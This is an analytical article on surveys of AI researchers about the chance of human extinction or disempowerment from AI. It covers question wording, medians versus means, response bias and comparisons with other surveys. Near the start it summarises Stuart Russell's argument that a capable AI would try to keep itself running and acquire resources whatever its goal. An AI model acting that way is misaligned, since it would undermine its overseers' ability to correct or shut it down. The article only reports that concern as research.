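# What surveys of machine-learning researchers show about their estimates of catastrophic AI risk

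## What were the researchers asked, and what did they answer?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires for people who publish research on artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with Katja Grace leading each time. Most of the questions are about how fast the technology will advance, such as when a machine will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do a surgeon's job. Fewer are about the consequences, and in some of these AI Impacts asks for the probability that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer has been 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

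AI Impacts also showed some respondents a summary of the worry behind these questions, taken from a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that the goal engineers give an advanced AI system may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to pin down. He adds that a capable enough system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, whatever its goal, since both help it succeed. He compares the result to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of those who read the summary called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

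### Who took part

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,271 people, chosen at random from everyone who had published at those conferences the year before. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 answered between June 12 and August 3.

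The 2023 survey was much bigger. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR (another machine-learning conference), AAAI or IJCAI (two broader AI conferences), or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of about 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 answered in October 2023. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, though the response rate was only 15%, compared with 17% the year before. Widening the pool could have changed the results, but Grace and colleagues found that the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the 2023 sample, held very similar opinions to the sample as a whole. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, so the results can be compared across years.

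### The questions

One question on risk went to everybody, and it rests on an assumption. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents leave aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They also consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. They then suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and judge its overall effect on humanity in the long run, by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

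- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

Because of the assumption, even someone who thinks HLMI is centuries away has to answer as if it were coming. The assumption was not far from the group's combined forecast, which in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues without major disruption. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

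"Extremely bad" is a vague phrase, so in 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions to find out what people meant by it. Respondents give a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no assumption about HLMI and no list of alternatives. Each respondent sees one of three versions at random. In the general version the cause is future AI advances, and in the control version it is human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third version, added in 2023, repeats the general wording with a limit of 100 years.

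Under this design, AI Impacts showed only a quarter of the 2023 respondents the version that asked about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Only about a quarter of respondents therefore gave a figure for it, which has been misread as a sign that the rest refused to answer. Across all three versions, 2,637 people answered, or 95% of those who took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

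### The answers in 2023

Reports of the survey give both medians and means, which differ a good deal. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so half of the respondents gave that figure or more. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The table combines results from the journal article with the more detailed statistics on the direct questions from the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

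| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

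The last column counts everyone who answered 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues describe this group in two ways in the journal article. In the abstract they write of people who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the text on the direct questions they write "greater than 10%". Only "at least" fits the results for the control version, where the median was exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been higher.

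The version about losing control of AI produced the highest figures, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster and so cannot be more probable than disaster from AI advances of any kind. When the same thing happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either chance differences between the groups or people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The gap is also smaller than the medians of 5% and 10% make it look. On the general version, 47% of people answered 10% or more, compared with 51% on the version about losing control. Because people mostly answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

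An invented example shows how the mean can be so much higher than the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. These are almost the same as the real results for the general version, 5% and 16.2%. The two highest answers contribute 120 of the 163 points. If the highest answer had been 20% instead of 70%, the mean would have dropped to 11.3%, but the median would still be 5%.

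A median of 5% is the middle answer, not the share of researchers who expect extinction, and researchers can disagree widely around it. In the invented group, six of the ten give the disaster a chance of 5% or more, including two who think it at least as likely as not. Only two gave exactly 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines about the 2023 results were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim fairly describes the view of the median researcher, but of few others.

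Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general version of the question and found that they ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. About one researcher in twenty therefore put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% or higher. This is the closest thing in the data to the claim that "5% of researchers expect extinction", and its match with the median answer of 5% is a coincidence.

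The five-outcome question produced less extreme answers, perhaps because each person had to divide 100% among the outcomes. In the 2023 survey, one respondent in ten still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave that outcome a 0% chance.

In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists therefore leaves out much of what they answered.

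It is less clear which catastrophe respondents had in mind. The direct questions were meant to find out. Their medians were close to the median for an "extremely bad" outcome, so Grace and colleagues suggest that most of that probability was for extinction or a comparable loss of human control. This is plausible but uncertain, because the means are much further apart, at 9% on the five-outcome question and 14% to 19% on the direct ones. Respondents also gave no separate figure for literal extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace allows that extinction itself may make up only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote comments about other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The usual summary, "a 5% chance of extinction", is therefore narrower than what the researchers answered.

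The risk estimates are also a poor guide to what respondents wanted done. In 2023, 70% thought society should give more priority to AI safety research. They were split on the speed of AI progress. About 35% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if progress slowed down over the next five years, 38% if it sped up, and 27% if its pace stayed the same. And 55% believed that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, though presumably many were thinking of the public, not their colleagues. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

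### Changes since 2016

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

The median was 5% in both years, partly because respondents tended to give round numbers. In 2022, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, so a few more answers of 10% would have doubled the median. In 2023, doubling it would have taken many more such answers.

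It would be easy to conclude that researchers worried less in 2023 than in 2022. The case for that is weak. The mean for an extremely good outcome fell slightly as well, so respondents had moved some of their probability from both ends of the scale toward the middle. The direct questions, moreover, show almost no change:

| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
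|---|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |

Only 149 and 162 people answered these two versions in 2022, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. A fall of a third, like that in the mean answer to the five-outcome question, probably would have shown up. Over the same period, the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, so the researchers changed their views on when advanced AI would arrive far more than on how dangerous it would be.

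### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was slow to publish the answers. In October 2025 Grace described them as "coming soon". People were still waiting in March 2026, including the creator of *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a question on the prediction market Manifold. Users bet on whether the 2024 survey's median probability for an extremely bad outcome is above 5%, and the creator postponed the deadline until the results are out. In November 2026 Kauk still used the 2023 answers to represent what AI researchers think.

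The 2023 figures therefore remain the ones to cite from this series, though they are now three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. That result is an opinion about policy and cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. In 2023, only about a third of ESPAI respondents preferred slower AI progress, though they were answering a milder question about its pace.

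## Do the answers show what AI researchers in general believe?

Fewer than one in six of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey did so. If those who didn't respond think differently about AI risk, the medians describe only the respondents, not the field. Critics have also questioned the wording, the funding, and whether respondents who answer "5%" really mean it. The evidence is fairly good that worry about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but weaker for the exact figure of 5%.

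### Who answered

AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 authors on its list. The 15% response rate is based on the 18,459 addresses that worked; the other 1,607 failed. That rate is not unusually low for such a large mailing. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about machine consciousness, had a response rate of 6.2%. Its similarly vague invitation went out in May 2024 to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022.

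Even with a normal response rate, the sample could be skewed if people's opinions about AI affected whether they answered. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also sent at least four reminders and offered $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey it expected to take about 16 minutes. Payment gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. In a pilot, people who were offered money responded at a much higher rate than people who were not, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

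The disguise was imperfect, because the emails contained links to earlier rounds and some of the organizers' names and affiliations. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Every combination of logos drew responses from 8% to 9% of people before reminders, although she writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this was not a careful experiment. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 looked at the questions and left. They could see three pages at most, and only the third mentions human extinction.

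After the survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

These gaps would distort the results only if the groups also held different views, and they mostly did not. The median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of either sample. The clearest difference was among people who had been undergraduates in Asia. They were somewhat less likely to answer, and those who did gave a median of 10%, which suggests that researchers as a whole may be more worried than the results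 show.

AI Impacts could look up people's jobs and citations, but not their opinions. Researchers with the same record may feel very differently about AI risk, and that could affect whether they answer the survey. The best evidence on this comes from a question about how much thought respondents had already given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Those who chose "a little" or "very little", meaning they had discussed it a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as respondents as a whole.

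People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote a view on it, so Grace is right that a rush of worried researchers cannot explain the 5% median. But this gives us little information about people who know the arguments, think they are nonsense and avoid the survey.

The median was higher, at 9%, among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". Grace and colleagues say the reason is unclear. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or worry may lead people to think about it. On the five-outcome question, the medians for people who had thought more and less were both 5%. The journal article also reports that 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% figure is impossible if the median for the same people was 5%, so the medians are safer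 to use.

### How much the missing answers could matter

In 2023, 58% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These roughly 1,600 people were about 9% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. The views of the 85% who did not respond are unknown.

The median could change without a huge difference between respondents and non-respondents. For half of everyone contacted to give 5% or more, about 49% of non-respondents would have to do so. If only 45% did, for example, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%. Worry would be rare only if the difference were much larger. The share of the whole group giving 5% or more would fall to a quarter only if about one non-respondent in five gave such an estimate, a third of the rate among respondents. Nothing in the comparisons suggests a gap that large.

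Asking non-respondents directly has produced very little information. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they were declining, and twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace estimates from this that people with such objections might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. Suppose that all the objectors would have answered below 5% and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. If objectors were 10% of non-respondents, 53% of everyone contacted would still give 5% or more. If they were a sixth, as two in twelve would imply, just under half would.

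Müller and Bostrom ran into the same difficulty with an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They report that a conference speaker turned down their questionnaire in 2012 or 2013, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They suspected that people who found human-level AI unlikely were not responding, so they chose 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and none of them expected human-level AI unusually late, but three people are too few to settle the question. Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently.

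The effect of people who quit partway through the survey is much easier to judge. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who quit and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

The same argument does not work for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished. In the worst case, everyone who dropped out would have given a low estimate, and the true median would be near the 31st percentile of those who finished, which could easily be below 5%. However, the medians hardly changed in 2023, when almost nobody dropped out, so the people who left in 2022 were probably not all skeptics.

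### Who asked, and how

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part because of them. He told Scientific American that many were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that, under this assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

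The assumption does not explain the results, because the direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment did not include it and their medians were just as high or higher. The wording also didn't force anyone to express worry, since respondents could answer 0% and many did. In the FAQ, Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

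Dietterich still has a point about emphasis. Asking for the probability of a disaster suggests that it is worth taking seriously, and some people may give it a few percent for that reason alone. Nearly every ESPAI respondent had to consider the possibility, so the survey cannot show how many would have raised it themselves.

He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the questions do not specify how extinction would come about. Grace largely accepts that the answers are guesses, but replies that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about this. Her reply supports using the answers to find out what researchers think, but not treating 5% as a reliable forecast.

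Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation for a more ordinary reason: she does not usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that the survey would attract people with less email and a stronger wish to be heard, "so more junior people". She was right that prominent researchers were less likely to answer. Whether this changed the results is a separate matter, and Grace and colleagues checked by comparing senior respondents with the rest:

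| Respondents in 2023 | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is true when it is measured by citations but less true when it is measured by years of experience. Among people with at least 20 years in their field, slightly under half put the risk at 5% or more, so that group's median was below 5%. The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they knew best. More answers from experienced researchers might have lowered the overall figure a little, but not close to zero.

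Mitchell's other complaint was that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. The data provide no way to correct for this. The results describe people who publish at large technical venues, and researchers who study discrimination or privacy may see the subject differently.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers think these connections may have influenced the questions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

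Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to respondents, and she finds it odd to suppose that AI Impacts would spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results for its funders. She adds that she has written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction. Outsiders cannot verify her motives, but they can check the work, because the questions and anonymized data are public and the team registered its plan for the 2023 survey and analysis in advance. It is hard to see how the funders could have changed the answers without leaving a trace. They may well have influenced the choice of subject, since they paid for a survey that asks about extinction.

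### What a stated 5% means

Even in a perfectly representative sample, people's answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question, an effect psychologists call framing. In the ESPAI, for example, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of HLMI, which requires machines to outdo people at every *task*. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116.

The gap of about 70 years makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have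 made full automation seem further off. Still, the gap was more than 60 years in all three rounds, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the date for occupations is almost meaningless except for comparison with other years.

The way a question was asked also had a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone would be after a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

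The answers about catastrophe were also inconsistent, but less so. The median was higher for loss of control than for AI disasters of any kind. Mowshowitz suggests that the mention of losing control may have made people think of a danger they had overlooked. He considers both medians misleading because so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and he puts the "real" one at about 8%. On this evidence, wording changes the risk estimates by a few percentage points, far less than it changes the dates. But every version asked for an ordinary percentage, and asking in a different way might change the estimates much more.

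An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) suggests that the way a question is asked can change people's estimates. They asked college graduates to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

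If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the ESPAI medians would say almost nothing about how large they think the risk is. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this:

- A person who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%.
- Many respondents answered 10%, 50% or more. If 5% is really a confused way of writing a tiny number, these answers need an explanation as well.
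- People who had thought a lot about advanced AI had presumably had more time to compare it with other unlikely events, yet they gave similar or higher estimates.
- As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily the better ones.

The first two reasons are good evidence against a simple rounding error, but less convincing against the possibility that people have no settled number in mind and take their sense of scale from the question. Such people may see 5% as small on a scale from 0 to 100 but huge next to the chance of being struck by lightning. The third reason is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worried people may simply think about the subject more. They also suggest that AI researchers' training with numbers may protect them from being swayed by the question's scale, which is plausible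 but untested. A future ESPAI could test this by showing the lightning example to a random half of its respondents.

For now, it is safer to rely on the general pattern of answers than on any exact figure. Grace seems to agree, since she called the widespread belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage in a news report quoted by OODA Loop.

### Why the figure is not a probability of extinction

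The direct questions in the 2023 survey asked for the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think extinction alone is. Two researchers could both answer 5% even if one thought the two outcomes equally likely and the other gave 4.9% to people surviving but permanently losing control of their affairs, and only 0.1% to everyone dying. Press reports typically presented the figure as the chance of extinction alone, as in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

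AI Impacts made the direct questions broad to include any future that would effectively be the end for humanity. But Grace acknowledges that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so quoting only one of them can mislead readers about what researchers fear and how much they fear it.

Gizmodo's opening sentence also wrongly gives 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median answer to the question about losing control was 10%, and that question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

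## Do other surveys and other groups of experts agree?

Other surveys have produced estimates from under 1% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who answered and which event they had in mind. Few of the surveys are similar enough to the ESPAI to compare directly.

The table lists the other main surveys by date, starting with Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Grace and colleagues collected the 2019 and 2022 results from other studies. The 2024 result comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study that asked authors of AI papers to name their greatest worry. The last row is from a poll of attendees at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the study of threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Superforecasters are people with a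 proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

| Who answered | Answers | Event | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI specialists and philosophers (2012–13) | 170 | Existential catastrophe, assuming HLMI | None | Mean 18% |
| Authors at NeurIPS and ICML (2019) | 524 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | None | Median 2% |
| Language-processing researchers (2022) | 327 | AI catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% called it plausible |
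| Superforecasters (2022) | 88 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts (2022) | Some of a group of 59 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| General existential-risk experts (2022) | 15 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| Authors of AI papers (2024) | 3,718 | Existential risk as the respondent's greatest worry about AI | None | 3.4% named it |
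| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk (2026) | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### Similar questions, different groups

The 2019 survey is the closest match to the ESPAI. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and asked them to divide 100% among the same five outcomes. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every ESPAI round from 2016 to 2023. At most half of Zhang's respondents can have answered 5% or higher, compared with 58% in the 2023 ESPAI. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20%, the same as in the 2016 ESPAI. It is unclear why the median for an extremely bad outcome was lower, but the difference suggests that even a very similar survey of much the same population can produce a median less than half as high.

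Müller and Bostrom also used five outcomes, but they published means, so their 18% is not directly comparable to a median of 5%. Their figure also combines groups with very different views. The mean was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI. It was 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, and attendees responded at much higher rates and supplied about two-thirds of the answers. The two technical groups, the most-cited authors and the Greek association members, had a combined mean of about 7%, close to the ESPAI's 9% in 2023.

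The poll of AI safety leaders shows even more clearly how results depend on who is polled. Its wording resembles the ESPAI's direct questions, but the median was 25% and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers invited people because they work on preventing an AI disaster, and people who choose such careers tend to think the disaster fairly likely. The question also covered disasters of every kind, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The 25% is a reasonable guide to opinion among the attendees who agreed to share their answers, but not among AI researchers in general.

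*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the ESPAI question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original question in the ESPAI, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the gap partly to the fact that people had chosen to attend, but the adapted question also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space for a number. The survey also took place more than two years after the ESPAI, and AI had advanced a great deal in between.

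Two surveys did not ask for a probability. One asked the language-processing researchers whether an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was "plausible", a word that one person might use for a 1% chance and another only for a 30% chance. Humanity could also survive such a catastrophe. In the other, a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. That result is consistent with the ESPAI, where many optimists also saw some chance of disaster.

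### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The 2022 forecasting tournament covered a narrower event than the ESPAI. Extinction was defined as a human population of fewer than 5,000, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose control did not count. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is therefore compatible with the ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The 3% estimate is also very imprecise, as Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, which reflects the uncertainty that comes from a small sample.

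The same AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was about 2%. The experts' median was four times their median for extinction by the same date, and the superforecasters' was more than five times theirs, which is a good reason to check what "catastrophe" means in each survey before comparing them.

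The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Part of this gap has little to do with AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. The experts know more about the technology, but people may specialize in a danger because they already take it seriously.

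A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so these figures show how far apart informed people can be but not how common either view is.

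More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked panelists for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the fast one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 in the fast one.

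The panel's question and the ESPAI's overlap, but each covers some outcomes that the other leaves out. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count for the panel even if the survivors recovered, while permanent loss of control would count in the ESPAI even if nobody died. The panel adds evidence that experts' estimates depend heavily on how capable they expect AI to become. People who answer the ESPAI's general question also have to judge how capable AI will become, but their answers don't reveal that judgment.

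The panelists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, so superforecasters' low estimates for extinction do not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

In another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged each of 24 risks to have more than a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes, even if society took practical steps to reduce them. Five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, were above 10%. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the research team's summary of the study, shows that a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these percentages are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

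### Why only 3% named existential risk

The University College London survey does not necessarily contradict the ESPAI, because the two measure different things. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and about 3% named existential risk. The ESPAI figures of 5% and 10% are medians of researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues compiled a list of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, offered no payment, and kept the survey open for a month in the summer of 2024. Over three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and 71% had PhDs. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, more than the 2,778 in the 2023 ESPAI.

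This survey's response rate is given as either 7.6% or about 4% of the people contacted. The team's own figure, 7.6%, counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the lower figure counts the 4,260 responses used in the analysis. The 7.6% figure is fairer to compare with the ESPAI's 15%, which also includes people who stopped partway through.

In the analysis, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%.

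That figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although the ESPAI's direct questions cover severe disempowerment and one version is specifically about losing control of AI. Adding both to the original figure gives at most 8.4% of respondents, just behind misinformation. Some of those answers were about milder problems, such as relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether its aims match ours.

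This is compatible with a 5% median because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and a 95% chance that fake videos will damage elections. She might well tell O'Donovan that misinformation worries her most and enter 5% in the ESPAI. If every researcher answered this way, nobody would name existential risk and the median would still be 5%. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1% might name it as their greatest worry because so much is at stake.

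The ESPAI itself provides better evidence than an invented example. In the question on eleven dangers that Grace and colleagues put to 1,345 respondents, these five most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
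- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- worsening economic inequality: 71%

In the ESPAI's chart of eleven scenarios, ordered from most to least concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh, and powerful AI systems reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. So the ESPAI's respondents also ranked everyday harms above loss of control, even though the sample as a whole gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or something comparable. Grace and colleagues note that "concern" could reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. For each of the eleven scenarios, though, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

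Another difference between the surveys is that people answering the ESPAI's five-outcome question had to assume HLMI would exist, while O'Donovan's respondents could ignore existential risk simply because they didn't expect HLMI. About half of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI.

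### Should surveys ask for probabilities at all?

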